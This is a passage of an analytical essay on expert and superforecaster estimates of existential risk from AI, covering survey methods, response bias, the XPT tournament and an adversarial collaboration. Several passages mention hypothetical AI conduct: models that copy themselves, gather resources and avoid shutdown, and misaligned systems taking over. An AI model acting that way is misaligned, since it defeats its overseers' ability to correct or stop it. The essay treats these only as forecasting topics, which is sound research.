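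AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers would behave like this. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and felt they had to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10% or 50%, which are very unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny number. Researchers who have thought more about the subject, and so have had more chances to compare it with other rare events, do not give lower estimates. These are good reasons, but none of the extinction questions included example odds, so the survey has not tested this directly.

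When the team put the general question to new samples in 2022 and 2023, the median stayed the same and the mean hardly changed. This doesn't show that individual researchers have stable beliefs, because small changes in wording produced differences that no coherent set of beliefs would allow. The most likely explanation is that most researchers have no settled number in mind and work one out on the spot from whatever the question suggests to them. The survey therefore supports "somewhere between 5% and 20%" better than any particular figure in that range. Even the range comes with a caveat, since nobody has given researchers the lightning example.

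Vaguer judgements may be less sensitive to how a question is worded. The team defined AI safety research in two ways, one of which included work on biased models. Answers about how much society should prioritise it did not measurably differ between the two definitions. Overall, 70% of respondents wanted it prioritised more than it was.

The wording effects also make it hard to compare different surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023 only 35% of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted in three years, but the questions differed, so the two results don't show by how much.

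### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the people the team reached in 2023 did not respond, and about 90% did not respond in the latest round. In the latest survey, the 51% who put the risk at 10% or more were about 760 researchers, or 4% of the addresses on the invitation list. This result shows that half of the field holds this view only if those who did not respond think much like those who did.

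Low response rates are normal for surveys like this. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and Grace and colleagues used it to predict a rate of about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. The results could still be skewed if people's opinions about AI risk influenced their decision to respond, but the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 15% of people who opened the survey and looked at the questions left without answering any, and most of them had probably not reached the page that first mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey.

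Some specialists in AI safety recognised the survey and were keen to take part. There can't have been very many of them, because only 10.3% of respondents called the social effects of superhuman machines a particular interest of theirs. The answers also don't resemble those of the self-selected audience at Harvard, whose median was in the 40–60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

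People may also decline to take part because they dislike the subject. In the latest round, the team asked those who declined to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. One or both may have thought that talk of long-term risks distracts from present harms. Twelve answers out of tens of thousands of people are too few to show how common such objections are.

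Other differences between those who answer and those who don't are easier to measure. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 report, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, with a median of 10%. Correcting for their lower response rate would slightly raise the survey's risk estimates.

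The sampling method also introduces bias, because the survey reaches only people who chose a career in AI and published in it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The effect on risk estimates is unclear, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may expect either great benefits or great danger from it. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the team drew its names.

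Grace's most persuasive evidence against a large bias is that the median estimate of the risk was also 5% among respondents who had hardly considered the subject. They had discussed it a few times at most, and some could not remember ever thinking about it, so fear of AI can't have drawn them to the survey.

This answers the charge of bias but raises a different problem. If people who have barely thought about superhuman machines give the same median as everyone else, 5% may just be what people say about something they find unlikely but can't rule out. They might have said it whether the danger was large or small, in which case their answers would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Grace makes the more modest claim that the survey refutes the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. It does so convincingly, since even the 760 or so people in the latest round are too many to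 dismiss as a fringe.

### Machine learning and knowledge of the risk

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research with no known special skill at forecasting. In 2023, neither career length nor citation count made a significant difference to when researchers expected superhuman AI, though both should have if experience in machine learning taught people when it will arrive. Researchers who had studied at Asian universities, however, expected it 11 years earlier than the rest. The median estimate of extinction risk did not differ between industry and academia. These results don't show that the researchers are wrong, but they suggest that their forecasts depend less on technical skill than their job titles imply.

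When the team asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". But a researcher can know AI research well without knowing the arguments about AI risk.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship in which he was taking part. Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, and their agreement with nine statements.

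Field found that the opinions formed two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who think that future systems will have no goals of their own also tend to think that we can always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control also tend to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents do not divide neatly between the two clusters. Of all respondents, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% said both.

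Many of the experts did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Another 21% knew the term well or fairly well. People who knew such terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

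The link is weaker than his conclusion suggests. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Much of the correlation may also come from a handful of safety researchers, probably seven, since their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh. They were far less likely than the others to think the risks overstated, and they knew the terms because of their job. Seven such people could produce much of a correlation this weak even if knowing the terms had no effect on anyone else's opinion.

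If the link is real, learning the arguments might make people worried, or worried people might be more likely to learn the arguments. In an experiment that bears on this, Field had respondents rate the nine statements, read a short, randomly assigned text, and then rate the statements again. The text was a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. If knowledge causes concern, the warnings should have raised concern more than the magazine article did. Concern rose slightly on average, but too little to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

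This result is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics change their minds once they encounter the arguments, because just 87 people got beyond this stage, about 22 for each text, and five minutes is too short to master a field. Someone unmoved by a page of Russell might still change their mind after reading about the subject for a year.

The 2023 survey allows another check. Researchers who had thought about the social effects of superhuman machines "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about them little or very little. Grace and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether the thinking caused the concern or the other way round. (A table in the same paper shows a much wider gap, with 71% of the thoughtful group and 34% of the others giving an extremely bad outcome more than 10%. It is best ignored. It also has only 41% of the thoughtful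 group giving an extremely *good* outcome more than 10%, while another table puts that group's median for such an outcome at 15%.)

The 5% estimate from people who had barely thought about the subject counts against Field's explanation. If scepticism came mainly from ignorance, the least informed should have put the risk close to zero. His own data also show that people can hold an idea without knowing its name. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in advanced systems. Knowing the term may mainly show that someone has read the work of people who are worried about AI.

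Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. A sceptic could infer that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works, but that inference would be no better than Field's. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to record researchers' opinions before they met the arguments, randomly assign some of them to study the subject for months, and then compare the groups. Both explanations probably contain some truth, so an outsider should not dismiss a calm researcher as ignorant or assume that a specialist's worry comes from knowledge alone.

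### Eighteen risks above 10%

The highest figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

The low threshold for a catastrophe explains much of the result, because $100 billion in losses was enough. A cyberattack that stopped payments across a continent for a few weeks might cost that much without killing anyone, so these figures are not estimates of the risk of extinction.

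The 18 risks also cannot be added together, because they can overlap. The list includes both "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and a single attack by a dangerously capable system could count under both. If each risk had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if the risks were independent, but little more than 10% if one event lay behind all 18. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduced the study to a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years, though the experts were not asked for a single overall figure.

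The experts also rated only the risks in which they had expertise. Nobody had to guess about an unfamiliar subject, but this brings back the selection effect among specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports another question that avoids this effect, in which every expert saw all 24 risks and chose the three that worried them most over the next five years. The experts agreed on very little. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth on this question but twentieth when specialists rated severity.

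When the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers in November 2026, some of them declined to estimate the risk. Refusals can greatly affect the results of a small poll. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of 50 people refuse and that 18 of the remaining 35 say 10% or more. The median is then at least 10%. If all 15 would have given figures below 10%, the share at 10% or more would fall from 51% to 36%, and if all of them would have said 10% or more, it would rise to 66%. People may refuse because they think the risk is too remote to discuss, or because they are worried but think any number would be made up. In Grace's 2023 survey, by contrast, people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Some of those answers may have come from researchers who would have told a reporter that they had no idea.

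## What the forecasting contest on existential risk found, and why its two sides did not converge

Most researchers who answer Grace's surveys seem to work out their estimates on the spot. The XPT gave its participants from June to October 2022, put them in teams, and offered them money for forecasting well and arguing well. The organizers hoped that subject experts and skilled forecasters would learn from each other and move closer together, but Scott Alexander recounts in *The extinction tournament* (2023) that they didn't.

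### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's summary swaps the two numbers, but its tables include answers from 88 superforecasters. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological threats and 9 in climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general. The organisers wrote to university departments, company laboratories and organisations concerned with existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Several hundred people applied, and the organisers picked those with the most relevant backgrounds.

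Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, describes the four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined a team made up either of superforecasters or of experts from every field, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that each contained both groups, and asked participants to revise again. Finally, every team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts at each stage, and together they wrote more than five million words.

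All participants answered the main questions about extinction and global catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from annoyance to extinction.

The institute paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' answers accurately. The organisers included the second condition because they had no other way to reward a good forecast for 2100.

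### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

An organiser can't score forecasts of extinction like forecasts about the next year or two, by waiting for the outcome, working out Brier scores and paying the winners. A betting market doesn't solve the problem. A contract might pay $100 if AI has caused human extinction by 2100 and nothing otherwise. No buyer could ever collect, so even a selfish trader who thinks extinction is 90% likely should refuse to pay a dollar for it. Sellers would keep the buyer's money in every future in which they were alive to spend it, so the price would stay close to zero whatever traders believed. Forecasting sites that award points have the same flaw, since a player who always answers 0% can never lose points.

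One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. A sceptic gives the pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist repays it with interest in ten years if humanity is still here. If the ordinary interest rate is 5%, the repayment on a normal loan would be $163. A sceptic who believed in a 10% risk of extinction would want 163 / 0.9, or about $181, to make up for the chance of never being repaid. But a lender who saw no risk of extinction and charged slightly over 6% would also receive $181, so an observer could not tell whether the extra interest reflected a risk from AI or doubts about the borrower's finances.

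The Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate about low probabilities, even when someone can pay them. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, their expected score gets worse by (p − q)². Someone who believes 1% but carelessly reports 0.03% worsens their expected score by 0.0097², or about 0.00009. In a contest that paid $1,000 per point, this would cost them about 9 cents. Karger says in the interview that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the right answer lies between 20% and 80%, and that nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

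Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommended a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgements. The XPT used it for every date after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would answer. They scored higher the closer their predictions were to those groups' actual answers, and the institute could calculate the scores without waiting for 2100.

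Reciprocal scoring rests on the idea that someone who has to guess what a skilled panel will say, and who knows nothing about its members' quirks, can do no better than study the evidence and assume the panel will do the same. This idea has some experimental support. When the method's inventors randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal or ordinary scoring, the two groups were about equally accurate.

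The method goes wrong when people do know the quirks. A participant who found a powerful new argument for a risk of 10%, but expected the superforecasters to keep saying 0.4%, would earn more by predicting 0.4%. Reciprocal scoring was designed for panels that work independently, but XPT participants had months to learn one another's opinions. As Hadshar describes the scheme, the score depended only on these guesses about others, so participants were not directly rewarded for their own forecasts for 2100.

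People who were better at predicting others' forecasts, a test called reciprocal scoring, tended to be less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, far below the other experts' forecasts. Hadshar suggests that this would justify giving more weight to low forecasts if people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate about the distant future. Nobody has established that they are, and there is good reason to doubt it. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

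People also tend to assume that others think as they do. More than half of the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates, so anyone with a low estimate could have scored well by assuming that everyone else shared it. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

### The gap in 2100

Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute and Karger report these medians for 2100. The experts in each row specialize in that danger, except in the two rows for all causes, which cover experts from every field.

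| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
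| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |

(At one point in the interview Karger gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI. Those are the totals for all causes.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* stresses that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but as a ratio the gap on extinction by nuclear weapons is almost as wide as the one on AI, so whatever divides the groups is probably not specific to AI. Such a gap would arise in any field whose members joined because they were worried, which is a selection effect, or in any field whose members have real knowledge that superforecasters lack.

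The comparison with biological risk is rougher, because the organisers asked about engineered pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the main tournament. The institute's funders worried that discussing these pathogens might spread dangerous information. Superforecasters put extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.01%, a seventh of their figure for nuclear weapons. Toby Ord ranks the two risks the other way round, with engineered pathogens at 3.3% and nuclear war at 0.1%. His estimate for pathogens is 330 times the superforecasters', while his 10% for AI is 26 times theirs. Both ratios exaggerate the disagreement, because Ord's figures run to 2120 and cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not just extinction. But they again suggest that superforecasters give unusually low estimates for other risks as well as AI.

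Asteroids and similar hazards were the only risks on which the two groups agreed. Karger takes this agreement as a sign that experts are not simply bad at handling tiny probabilities, since otherwise they would have overstated this risk as well. Both groups could count past events in the geological record. For risks without such a record, people have to rely on a general sense of how fragile civilisation is, which seems to vary a lot from person to person. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risk.

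The two groups disagreed much less about the technology. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters saw only a 2% to 3% chance. Superforecasters apparently expected very capable systems to arrive without radically changing the world.

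Hadshar reports a survey after the tournament in which the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, and the AI experts' was 6%. These are higher than the tournament medians for extinction caused by AI, which were 0.225% and 2%, but the survey asked about extinction from any cause. The tournament medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% and 6%. The people answering were not quite the same, but the whole increase could come from the change in the question, so it may not show that either group had been counting on AGI to arrive late or not at all.

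Although the superforecasters' estimates of the risk from AI were low, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks.

### Why so few people moved

Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds. Exhaustion may be part of the reason. By the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. The dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and many of their notes looked hastily written. Another participant kept wishing for video or voice calls, because they could not recall ever changing their mind in a comment thread. A third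 wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

The prizes can't have helped much either. Participants could earn money for persuading others but not for being persuaded. Someone who came to suspect that the other side was right had to rewrite their explanation and perhaps annoy their team, and their forecast for 2100 earned nothing whether or not they changed it.

If these were the main reasons, a smaller and better organised discussion should have brought people closer together. Scott Alexander similarly thought that many of the experts and superforecasters had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was probably not enough, even for clever people.

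### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, this time only on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned group had eleven domain experts. The organisers found the concerned experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading danger.

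Participants had eight weeks to read, write and talk, including by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers reported that, in follow-up surveys, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 started at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but not always in response to the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

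(The study's definition of existential catastrophe was narrow. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A comfortable humanity ruled by machines would not have counted, so the concerned group's figure for existential catastrophe in the usual sense might have been higher than 20%.)

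Converting the estimates to odds shows how far apart the groups are. The sceptics' median of 0.12% is odds of about 1:832, and the concerned group's median of 20% is odds of 1:4. A sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 208 to reach the concerned group's estimate, which is equivalent to nearly eight independent warnings that each doubled the odds. Averaging the two medians gives about 10%, which neither group would accept.

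The participants' main task was to look for *cruxes*, events that people could observe by 2030 and that would change their estimates. For each candidate, a participant gave the probability that it would happen, their estimate of existential catastrophe if it did, and their estimate if it did not. The present estimate has to be the weighted average of the other two. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person at 25% who thinks an event 20% likely, and who would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't:

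0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

They measured each crux against an imaginary oracle that told people whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. By their measure, the event in the example is 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle. At least half of the participants in each group had at least one crux that was as informative as that event.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave such a finding a probability of about 1%, and Karger says in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The odds would have to rise another 25-fold to reach the concerned group's 20%. If years went by without such a finding, the concerned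 group would worry less, but the sceptics' estimate would barely change because they had never expected one.

Rosenberg and colleagues looked at the pair of opponents on whose disagreement this crux had a middling effect compared with other pairs. The two were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer should, on average, narrow the gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%. Karger found this disappointing.

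No single question was expected to settle most of the disagreement, which is less surprising than it sounds. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, if one could be expected to, the two sides would already disagree less, because a sceptic who expected to be persuaded by 2030 should already have changed their mind. Several cruxes together could resolve more of the disagreement than one, but the study did not ask about combinations, so nobody knows how much more. A model that can avoid shutdown probably has other alarming abilities too, so a second such discovery would change minds less than the first.

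The two sides also differed on what evidence would shift their views. The concerned group would respond most to progress in alignment research, but also to a year-long war between major powers, which might set off a military race to build stronger AI. The sceptics would respond to new lethal technologies or to an AI system actually seeking power in a harmful way. Neither side expected to learn much from the near-term economic effects of AI or from many of the usual measures of its progress, although people mostly argue about these.

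Another crux shows how little the two groups trusted each other. Members of each said they would change their estimates considerably if their own peers changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a friend's change of mind would be a sign of surprising new evidence. That is sensible if one respects the friend's judgement. But every participant had just spent weeks with eleven people who held a very different opinion, and had hardly reacted to it.

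### Different starting points

Much of the remaining disagreement was about which past events to reason from, and had little to do with AI itself. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, which makes a rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived in the past, as when humans spread across the continents and the large mammals died out on most of them. Both reference classes are reasonable, and facts about today's AI systems can't show which one a future system belongs to.

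The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether that was a fault. One defended the group, arguing that a sceptic need only point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Another accepted this but didn't think it justified the group's trust in such arguments, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade a group of intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably no exception.

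A third reader noticed that the concerned group began its summary of its own position by saying that many things must go right for humanity to *avoid* extinction. The sceptics' summary of that position omitted this point, which suggests that the groups understood each other less well than the organisers believed. The omission matters because the probability of catastrophe depends on which outcome requires many steps. Suppose there are five steps, each with an 80% chance. If catastrophe requires all five, its probability is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If survival requires all five, the probability of catastrophe is about 67%. Adding more steps lowers the first figure and raises the second. A general distrust of long arguments is therefore a reason for calm only if catastrophe is the outcome that requires many steps, which is one of the things the two groups disagreed about.

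The two groups were much closer on the very long term. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. Severe harm meant extinction, a fall of at least half in the human population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (88% and 90%). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

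Timing can't explain all of the disagreement, though Karger concludes that it explains most of it. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, which is about 19 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. Either they expected the danger to start late, as the date of 2450 suggests, or most of their 30% was for the milder outcomes, and probably both are true. Agreement on such a question is also weak evidence about the risk, since people asked about the next thousand years may well say 30% or 40% because they have no idea.

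Still, several of these sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, so it is wrong to describe the group as thinking AI is safe. One thought governments should respond in the same way whether the chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high.

### Do people exaggerate when nobody can check?

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published account of the XPT, offers a psychological explanation for why the two sides did not converge. It argues that the lack of movement would be less puzzling if participants were ordinary people rather than ideal reasoners, and looked for confirmation of what they already thought, especially when events were less likely to prove them wrong. Two findings fit this explanation. Participants who believed strongly in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant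 dates but not for near ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

The first finding fits an innocent explanation just as well. Someone who sincerely thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses humans, and expects that to happen in the 2040s, should give an unremarkable forecast for 2024 and an alarming one for 2100. Careless believers would produce the same pattern, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

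The second finding is slightly better evidence, since it shows believers making a mistake, but the mistake was about other people. Anyone who finds an argument convincing is likely to overestimate how many others it will convince, whether or not the argument is sound.

Sceptics also risk no embarrassment, because nobody will be able to score a forecast of 0.1% for 2100 for many decades. If distant feedback lets people drift towards what they wanted to believe, the two sides should disagree more as the dates get further away. In the adversarial collaboration, they disagreed less. The concerned group's median was 167 times the sceptics' for 2100, but only a third higher for the next thousand years. This isn't a clean test, because the thousand-year question included milder outcomes and the participants were different. But the result counts against the view that missing feedback explains most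 of the gap.

Even ideal reasoners might have failed to agree. Suppose one participant thinks that arguments of the kind made for AI risk turn out to be right half the time, and another thinks they are right once in a thousand cases. The two could go through the argument together for four months, understand every step, and still disagree as much as they did at the start, because the argument contains no evidence about how often such arguments are right. A record of how similar arguments turned out in the past would help, but the participants had none.

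The psychological explanation may still be partly right. Researchers could test it by asking strong believers in AI risk for long-range forecasts on subjects they have no stake in. If their forecasts were just as extreme there, the cause would be a habit of mind rather than loyalty to a belief about AI. Worried participants also gave high estimates for nuclear and biological risk, which hints at such a habit, though many people who worry about AI belong to circles that worry about those dangers too.

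### The people the organisers chose

About 42% of the XPT's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. A critic could say the tournament mostly compared members of a movement worried about existential risk with people outside it.

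One reader of the institute's announcement thought there was a further selection effect. Superforecasters enter tournaments all the time, but it is odd for an expert to agree to spend months arguing with strangers about existential risk, so those who do may be unusually open to odd ideas. The reader took the experts' high dropout rate as a sign that many of them had second thoughts. The institute also noticed possible personality differences in the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question. But nobody gave either group a personality test, and meeting deadlines more often doesn't show that the sceptics were right about AI.

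Grace's surveys provide a check on the XPT's experts. Her general question got a median of 5% in 2023, and the XPT's AI experts gave 3%. Her question was broader and had no deadline, so it ought to get somewhat higher answers. If the XPT's recruitment inflated its experts' estimates, it didn't raise them above those of ordinary researchers. The adversarial collaboration's organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, so its estimates of 20% and 0.12% don't represent the views of experts and forecasters, respectively, in general.

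The opposite complaint is that the XPT's superforecasters were the wrong people to ask about AI. Their good records came from short-range questions. On the XPT questions that have resolved so far, they underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Perhaps people with equally good records and more interest in AI would have given higher estimates of the risk.

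Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters, a few of them superforecasters, who built their reputation on public forecasting platforms. Its three founders ranked among the top four on one of these, INFER, ahead of every superforecaster there. In 2022 eleven members gave a combined estimate of 38% for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if AGI is developed by 2070. The XPT's superforecasters gave 1% for extinction by 2100 on nearly the same assumption. Part of the difference is that Samotsvety's question had no deadline and covered more than extinction. But the group also gave a 25% chance that AI with the wrong goals would take over by 2100, leaving aside the possibility of an earlier catastrophe.

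The group's case for trusting it over superforecasters is partly anecdotal. One member points out that a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters were 84% confident that it would not. The member had put the chance of no invasion at 55%, which was better but still on the wrong side. It is also easy to find a few bad predictions by a group that makes hundreds. The leaderboard is stronger evidence, although it too concerns short-range questions.

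Samotsvety also has a selection problem. Some members joined through friends, which brought in more effective altruists. The group therefore published a separate figure for the five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining. Their figure was 23%, lower than the full group's but still far above the XPT superforecasters' estimates. Most members had at least skimmed a long report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and they had discussed it over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. Reading Carlsmith may have worried them, or the group may have attracted people who were already inclined to worry.

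The individual answers behind the 38% came from eleven people in the same small team and ranged from 4% to 98%. In odds, that is 1:24 to 49:1, a factor of almost 1,200. The concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of 208. Forecasters with excellent records can evidently study the same material, discuss it for weeks and still give almost any answer to this question.

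## How accurate the forecasters have been, and what newer panels say

Forecasters with excellent records disagree about extinction as widely as everyone else, so an outsider can't use records alone to decide whom to believe. But the XPT's participants also made predictions about the next few years, and the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to check them.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members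 of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like falling from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

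Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for school pupils.

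| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Earlier forecasts had also been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. The actual scores were higher than almost anything either the experts or the superforecasters had thought likely.

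The four results probably have a common cause, which is that AI in general advanced faster than people expected. If so, they amount to little more than one piece of evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2 to 4. If the results were independent and each group were a single forecaster, the ratios in the last column would multiply to about 65, and someone who had trusted both groups equally should then favour the experts' view by 65 to 1.

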